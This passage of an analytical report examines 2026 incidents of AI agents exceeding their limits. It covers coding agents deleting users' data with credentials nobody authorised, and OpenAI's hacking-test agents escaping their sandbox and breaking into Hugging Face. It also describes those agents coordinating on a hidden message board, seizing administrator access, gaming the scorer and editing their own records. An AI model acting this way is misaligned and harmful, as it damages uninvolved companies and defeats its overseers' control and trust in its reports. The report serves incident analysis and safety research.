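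This narrower motive could still lead to a rogue deployment. Agents usually work within limits on computing power, and training rewards them for appearing to succeed, so an agent running out of resources has a reason to take more. METR found no evidence that agents would want to keep such a deployment going after the task was over.

A misaligned agent's opportunity to cause harm depends on each company's own systems, and METR's evidence on this is uneven. METR placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to play the part of a misaligned model. This was the first test of its kind that any company had hosted. Rein found weaknesses in the safeguards, but METR judged that they would have been very hard for current models to exploit. The review's conclusion covers all four companies, but METR had no comparable test from the other three.

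METR also thought that monitoring an agent's written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed such reasoning for hard tasks. This is compatible with AISI's finding that models often don't mention cheating in their reasoning, since a model may need to write down how it will solve a hard problem but not that it is breaking a rule.

These conclusions apply to the models of early 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment from August to October 2026.

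METR has also asked for better evidence than it had in the spring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, as it later did at OpenAI. Those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour.

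## Deployed agents that deleted their users' data

METR could draw on AI companies' internal information, but most businesses that use agents have no outside reviewer. The first public account of an incident often comes from the person who lost the data, before anyone has investigated. That makes it hard to tell whether the agent went past its limits to finish a job or made a mistake.

### The PocketOS deletion

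PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live production database, which its customers relied on, and the backups stored in the same place. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the US company Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The main account of the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

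The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, and didn't know that it also allowed live data to be deleted. Railway's system accepted the request to delete the volume, which contained production data, without asking for confirmation.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so all later reservations and sign-ups were missing. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The firms first lost access to their data (a loss of availability) and then had to work from outdated records (a loss of integrity).

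Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane's post predates the recovery, so accounts that rely on it alone make the loss look permanent.

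### How the companies explained it

Railway published its explanation four days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from any other authenticated program. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

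Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Either way, the token gave far more access than its purpose required. In Bouke's model, *b*, the chance that the surroundings let an out-of-scope attempt succeed, was close to 1.

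Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". Abdelwahab explains it more mildly, saying that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and "that interpretation can drift". Crane also blamed Cursor, which had advertised guardrails against destructive actions. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either.

Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent technically had access because the token was in a file it could read, but nobody had authorized it to use the token this way. The incident resembles what Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, which most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required.

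### Two reports from autumn 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only evidence is the developer's own account, as the French site Developpez.com notes in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data and completed most of its tasks, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. While rebuilding a test environment, it mistook links to other locations for ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and the developer had no remote backup.

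Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had explicitly told the agent to change only a test copy. The agent broke this rule, but if the account is right, it seems to have done so by mistake, because it was wrong about where the test copy ended. Cross also reports that on 4 November Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it was only supposed to renumber pages. Baude got the files back because Dropbox, a file storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

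The other widely reported loss of the autumn probably doesn't belong in this category. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held it. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), which summarises that report, notes that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an AI agent. The premiere, scheduled for 22 November according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), was postponed to 2027.

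TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had also failed. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the raw footage survived, so the editors could put the season together again. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but a named broadcaster's investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources. Unless server logs show that AI was involved, the deletion shouldn't count as an AI incident.

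Reports like these can't show how often agents delete data, because they don't count the sessions that went well. They also can't show that Claude is worse than its competitors, even though it was reportedly the model involved at PocketOS, in the loss of the 48,000 files and in Baude's case. The blogger Vanlightly describes an earlier case in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted a user's files.

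### Overriding limits or making mistakes

On one view, the PocketOS agent deliberately overrode its restrictions to finish its task. Chandler writes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. If this view is right, the case belongs with the incidents in METR's catalogue.

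Six weeks before PocketOS lost its data, Princeton University researchers argued in a reply to CAISI that agents can be dangerous without being misaligned. They gave the deletion of production databases as an example of a catastrophic failure by an unreliable agent. Their argument rests largely on inconsistency, meaning that an agent may behave differently each time it receives the same input. In their example, an airline's customer service agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The airline then can't reliably enforce its refund policy, even though nobody has attacked the agent and it isn't pursuing any goal of its own.

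The cause of these deletions affects what to expect from better models. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes about where a folder link leads, but if the problem is that agents look for ways around obstacles, it may find more workarounds.

### What the Princeton researchers measured

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They used twelve metrics in four groups:

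- **Consistency:** whether an agent reaches the same result in repeated runs, takes the same steps and uses a similar amount of computing.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with technical faults, changes in the format of its data and instructions that mean the same thing in different words.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right.
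- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorized transactions, and how much harm results.

Consistency is separate from accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a company's tasks. The first always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, so the company can give those to a person. The second has a 20% chance of failing on any attempt at any task. If it tried every task five times, it would succeed all five times on only about a third of them, and the company couldn't tell in advance which attempts would fail.

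*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the study behind the reply, found that among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attributed to their having more ways to approach a task. On open-ended tasks, models had become no better in 18 months at telling which tasks they would fail. An agent in a situation like the PocketOS one needs this ability to decide when to request help. The study later covered 15 models and again found that reliability had largely stagnated.

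This is good evidence that agents are inconsistent, but weaker evidence about deleted databases. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, the category most relevant to the PocketOS case, and the researchers say that safety had improved in recent models. The data also end in late 2025, so they don't cover models from 2026.

Five runs per task are also too few to catch rare, serious failures. If an agent deletes something important in one run out of 200, five runs have about a 2.5% chance of including a deletion, and a 95% chance would require about 600 runs. An agent could therefore behave consistently in all five runs and still delete a database in its first month of use.

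The researchers also distinguish agents whose work a person approves before it takes effect from agents whose output is final. They expect that agents working alone in critical settings will need to be reliable 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, a level no agent was close to in March 2026. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day. The researchers class coding assistants as supervised, but nobody reviewed the deletion at PocketOS, so the assistant was in effect working alone. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

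### Evidence that could settle the question

The first thing to check is what the agent wrote before it acted. Noting that the deletion was forbidden and going ahead would suggest that it overrode a limit, while writing that the volume held only test data and was safe to remove would suggest a mistake. Crane's post includes the agent's command and its later apology, but not its reasoning before the deletion. Even a full record might not settle the matter, since AISI found that models often don't mention cheating in their written reasoning.

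The evidence that the agent broke an explicit rule is weaker than many reports suggest. The rule it quoted to Crane forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Chandler's paraphrase omits the word "git", which makes the rule seem to cover the deletion directly. A sensible employee would still have understood that deleting a whole volume was worse than anything explicitly forbidden. But failing to extend a rule to a case it doesn't name is different from reading a direct ban and ignoring it.

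Repeating the task under varied conditions would help most, but neither Crane nor Railway reports having done this. An investigator could rebuild the staging environment with harmless data and run the same task several hundred times. In some runs, the agent would have a working login, to test whether the lack of one led to the deletion. In others, it would be told beforehand that the volume also held live customer data. If it then left the volume alone, the original deletion probably came from a false belief about what the volume contained. If it still deleted the volume, or used the token despite a direct ban, a mistake would be a much less plausible explanation.

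Repeating a run without such changes can mislead. An agent that misbehaves in only some runs may still be misaligned, since even the models that blackmailed the fictional executive most often did not do so every time. An agent that deletes the same files in every run may be repeating a mistake, such as misreading a certain kind of folder link.

The published facts about PocketOS suggest a mixture of misaligned goal pursuit and error. The agent took a token meant for something else and used it for a deletion that nobody had requested. It may also have wrongly believed that the deletion would affect only test data. The case counts as misaligned goal pursuit because that category covers means as well as ends, and the operator did not intend the agent to use the token this way. METR's narrower standard requires a deliberate step that was clearly against the user's intention, and the public evidence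 doesn't quite establish that. The case of the 48,000 files fits error much better.

A delay before deletions became permanent, a requirement for human approval, or a token with narrower permissions would have limited the damage at PocketOS, whatever led the agent to act.

### Why an apology is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied, "I violated every principle I was given". It said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane called this a confession and presented it as proof that the agent had knowingly broken its rules. But those who think the deletion was an error can cite the same reply, because it describes a wrong guess.

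A model writes such an explanation after the event, from the text in its context. At PocketOS, that text would have included at least Crane's question, and probably the rules and a record of the agent's commands. A model can use this material to write a plausible account of its failure, whether or not that account describes what led to the deletion. It also loses nothing by admitting fault, while a person might lose their job. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

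Agents also get simpler facts wrong after an incident, such as whether data can be recovered. Vanlightly recounts that in 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, although he had told it not to touch anything. The agent then told him that restoring the database was impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. The PocketOS agent likewise described deleting a volume as the most "irreversible action possible", and Railway reversed the deletion two days later. Lemkin and Railway could test these statements by attempting a recovery, but a user has no comparable way to test what an agent says about its reasons.

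The tone of an agent's apology is also a poor guide to why it deleted the data. Claude Opus 5 responded "Sorry, typo" after wiping a developer's profile directory during a routine backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. That is far more casual than the reply Crane received, but the difference in tone doesn't show that Claude made a slip and Crane's agent defied its instructions. An apology is useful mainly for claims that can be checked against the logs, such as whether the agent looked up what the volume contained before deleting it.

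## What OpenAI's test agents did to OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike PocketOS, which was using the agent that damaged its business, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were until a week after it shut them out.

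This incident has a much fuller public record than the PocketOS deletion. Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their own investigation. OpenAI had asked these investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account for the earlier warnings and the later damage to OpenAI's own systems.

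### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test was ExploitGym, a capability evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it tested them without protections that its customers' versions have. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models refused fewer hacking requests than usual and that the filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. The tests also ran without OpenAI's usual production instructions or the second model that reviews an agent's risky actions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many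 of its training runs, but not in these evaluations.

Two models took part in the intrusion. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In its technical report, OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to persist at tasks and work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly in July, played a smaller part.

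### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came from training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the limits on its network access. On 12 May another agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unauthorized message board. On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed on the internet.

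By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. That day, agents also used other exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around then. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were still unaware of the board and its significance in early July.

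On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one possible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test.

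The agents kept control of the package service for another week. Late on 4 July it failed under their heavy use, and an investigation uncovered their administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and later that day they set up a new message board.

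Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several of these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, given how quickly agents got around the rebuilt service. But it would have given OpenAI two more weeks to investigate before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems.

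### From internet access to public disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a digest of the companies' published accounts.

| Date in July | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reached the internet and set up a new message board | |
| 9 | Took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | |
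| 10 | Found 14 exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and shared them | |
| 11 | Obtained Hugging Face's own credentials and ran code on its servers | |
| 12 | Reached administrator level in parts of Hugging Face's server network | |
| 13 | Copied private source code and regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
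| 17 | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems. Most of their actions failed, but agents can try thousands of things with little effort. Once they could run code on one server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

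Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the connections between several alerts exposed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's investigators then tried to analyse the agents' activity with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack material. OpenAI had relaxed such safeguards for the agents under investigation. The commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai,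 and ran it on its own machines.

OpenAI was slower to notice. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Its own alert, about activity inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read hundreds of stored secrets and took full control of a server in the research cluster.

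Responders found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

### Stolen secrets, altered systems and an outage

The greatest harm was to confidentiality. The agents obtained Hugging Face's credentials for databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging, code repositories and its private network. They downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. One stored object contained 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

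Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appear to relate to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The agents also read records of customers' searches. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against mistaking the five datasets for the full extent of the intrusion, because that count excludes internal databases, credentials and code.

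Agents also copied some private material to public places. One agent encrypted a copy of a private test file and uploaded it to a public dataset on Hugging Face. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't ensure that nobody had kept a copy of the data.

On 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's own secrets from a single store, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Such credentials could help an agent interfere with the system meant to catch it. The agents also changed OpenAI's cloud setup in a way that may have exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet.

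Access that agents stole during one test also remained usable after it ended. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to make themselves administrators again. This model comes from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but OpenAI trained the two differently. The damage at OpenAI therefore involved at least one model beyond the two involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

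The best-documented damage to integrity at Hugging Face is that agents ran code on 41 production servers. They had full control of at least one production machine. Even when such code changes no data, the owner can no longer assume that the server does only what it is meant to do. The agents also altered a private source repository and proposed a change to it, but the proposal was closed without being merged. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in its released software, and no sign that agents had written to its databases from the machines it examined.

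At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. The agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the package service with one they controlled. Any test that requested the trusted image could have run the agents' version instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On 19 July, the agents took over parts of the test environment. These changes could also have made the evaluation's scores unreliable, because the agents being tested controlled part of the system used to test them.

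The clearest loss of availability was the failure of the package service on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents had overloaded it. The outage lasted a little over a day, until a rebuilt version came online early on 6 July. Nothing published suggests that the agents were trying to bring the service down, and they lost their message board when it failed.

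Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" but reported no outage caused by the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its reconstruction, noted that the agent requested destructive cloud operations only as simulations, which would change nothing. This caution probably spared Hugging Face some damage, but companies can't count on it, since another agent with the same access might delete a server to reach its goal.

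### Other companies and the limits of the damage

During the intrusion, agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI found a few more such cases in other evaluations. It hasn't named all the services, but said it would notify their owners.

The agents took full control of one Modal customer's application, which required no login. They ran code in it and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal has said that the agents did not compromise its platform or the barriers between its customers, and Hugging Face later clarified in its own account that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

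From 9 to 13 July, agents stored credentials and other material using one person's account on a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account. But Hugging Face had found the same account in its own investigation, so the owner could easily have been suspected of an attack they knew nothing about.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the functioning and availability of its products. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Hugging Face says the agents did not tamper with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. Both companies can confirm only what their records show, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction of data in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken.

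### Uncompromised models that OpenAI had told to hack

The incident fits CAISI's category of uncompromised models because no published evidence suggests that an outsider tampered with the agents or tricked them. OpenAI says that "no human directed" their actions. Its account is more credible because an outside hijacker would have been a less embarrassing explanation for the company.

The outside investigation supports this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves. Greenblatt counted around 1,200 agents that used the message board. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

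To Hugging Face, this looked like an ordinary attack by an outsider. In its first notice, the company considered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable model without any. Either way, Hugging Face had to shut the intruder out and replace the stolen credentials. Only OpenAI's records could show that the models were uncompromised, so the same event can be an external attack for the victim and a case of misaligned goal pursuit for the operator.

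One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval on the message board. This resembles prompt injection, but the message came from another of OpenAI's agents, not from an outsider, so the incident still counts as misaligned behavior by models that weren't compromised.

A more serious objection is that OpenAI had told the models to hack. Its July disclosure describes an evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". People chose that goal, supplied the tools and computing power, and removed safeguards. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* concludes that one unusual test with a highly capable model can't show how often agents will behave this way. That seems right, and is a good reason not to generalize directly from the incident to an office assistant or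 a coding tool.

But an instruction to attack a program in a sandbox is not permission to attack another company. AISI distinguishes hacking that is part of the task from hacking outside its scope, and attacking another company is the second kind. Some agents recognised the difference. One wrote that its use of a leaked Hugging Face credential was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini notes, so the public can't check how clearly it ruled out other targets.

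The events of May also weaken the objection, because the agent with the spreadsheet tried to get past its network restrictions although it hadn't been told to hack anything. Being told to hack may help explain how far the July agents went, but agents were already willing to exceed their limits during other work.

The missing safeguards probably mattered a great deal. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This early result comes from OpenAI itself and covers a single kind of test, but it suggests that customers face a much lower risk than the July events alone would imply. The lack of safeguards doesn't mean the models were compromised, because the operator chose to run them that way.

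In Bouke's model, OpenAI's choices made agents more likely to try something outside their limits. The agents then made such attempts more likely to succeed by sharing the credentials and access they found. A calculation that treats each agent as working alone would therefore have underestimated the danger.

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was also an experiment that escaped its creator's control. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into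 the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

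## Why OpenAI's test agents left their assigned task

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have passed their test without doing so. Wijk and colleagues established from the transcripts that, within hours of setting up their main message board in July, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, because it didn't check how the agents got them. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this and fail them for cheating. OpenAI writes that they went on for days "for no improvement on evaluation score".

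OpenAI says its test agents left their assigned task because they couldn't solve it, were very persistent, and had been rewarded for shortcuts in training. It says unplanned contact between agents also contributed, by leading some of them to adopt each other's goals.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Each ExploitGym task names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve the hidden string. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By this measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

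Some of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the named flaw can't lead to the hidden string in 30% to 40% of tasks, or roughly 270 to 360. That is more than the 198 OpenAI counted. OpenAI's count may be lower because its scorer accepted the right string however an agent got it, so some tasks counted as solved may have no legitimate solution.

Agents running the main research model had been trained to persist, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI let some of them reason far more than the versions its customers use, and agents that could reason more were more likely to end up on the message board. This is close to the worst case in Bouke's model, in which an agent gets many attempts and never stops to hand the problem to a person.

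These figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the task's difficulty and how much from the time an agent spends running. An agent that quickly solves its task then stops, so it has little time to find a message board. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since a broken task keeps an agent running either way.

Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompt included a clear instruction to use only the named flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

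### What training had rewarded

When a scorer can't detect cheating, training rewards it like honest work. OpenAI found an example in its training records while investigating the incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, which it could only test from outside. It found an unintended way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on. The submission earned a reward, so training made similar conduct more likely.

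The reward reinforced the copying and the steps that led to it, including searching for another way in when the intended route was hard and carrying on after doubting that it was allowed. An agent that breaks into another company's systems takes much the same steps.

OpenAI's review of past training found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common during a run that contributed to the main research model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July. That caution is justified, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour went away. It also points out that people often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to punish.

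Most specification gaming doesn't damage security. An agent can falsify a speed measurement without leaving its sandbox, although this misleads whoever relies on the result. The harm spreads beyond the sandbox when the agent needs something that belongs to someone else. The ExploitGym agents wanted information about the scorer, and some thought they might find it at Hugging Face. The company's access controls then became another obstacle to a passing score, and its confidentiality was breached as a by-product of cheating on a test that had nothing to do with it.

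One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already shown the milder form of this behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that the model tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues more generally that a model trained to complete tasks acquires goals based on success: finishing the task at hand, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general. It calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of such goals having unintended results. OpenAI's training example supports the first two goals. The third is harder to establish, because an agent may collect credentials only to help with its current task.

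### How isolated agents came to cooperate

OpenAI meant the ExploitGym agents to work separately. But in other settings it trains its models to divide up a job and exchange information through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without that tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and replied in the same place. OpenAI found that the overall rate of such contact stayed fairly level during one training run, but more serious contact, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

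Agents running the main research model had also trained while the earlier message board existed. That may help explain why a new board appeared so soon after OpenAI wiped the old one.

The board let agents learn things that no agent could learn alone. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it never sees how the scorer responds. With others watching, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after its run ended. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took part in such experiments at the risk of failing their own tasks. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little of their computing budget left. While it was active, a single coordinator issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

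The investigators describe some of this as altruism, and agents did write about helping their "peers". But many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they shouldn't have, so they had little to lose. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agents also often shared useful discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. A simple drive to pass the test doesn't explain that, but OpenAI's training for teamwork might.

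That training may also have made agents too ready to accept instructions from each other. For instance, the agent that hesitated before running unauthorized code at Hugging Face had received another agent's approval. OpenAI reports that the message giving approval also set a six-minute deadline.

### The outside investigation and its limits

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

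Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack did.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover the warnings in May, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's account of what training had rewarded, which is central to its explanation, therefore has no outside confirmation.

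OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected their wording.

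A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. The three investigators couldn't read that much text in six days, so they delegated the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident that they would have noticed them.

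The investigators also couldn't rerun the main research model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had locked it away. Some agents had altered parts of their own records, although the alterations the investigators found were small. These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board comes from matching messages to transcripts and is fairly reliable, but claims about why agents joined depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

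### Answers or the scorer

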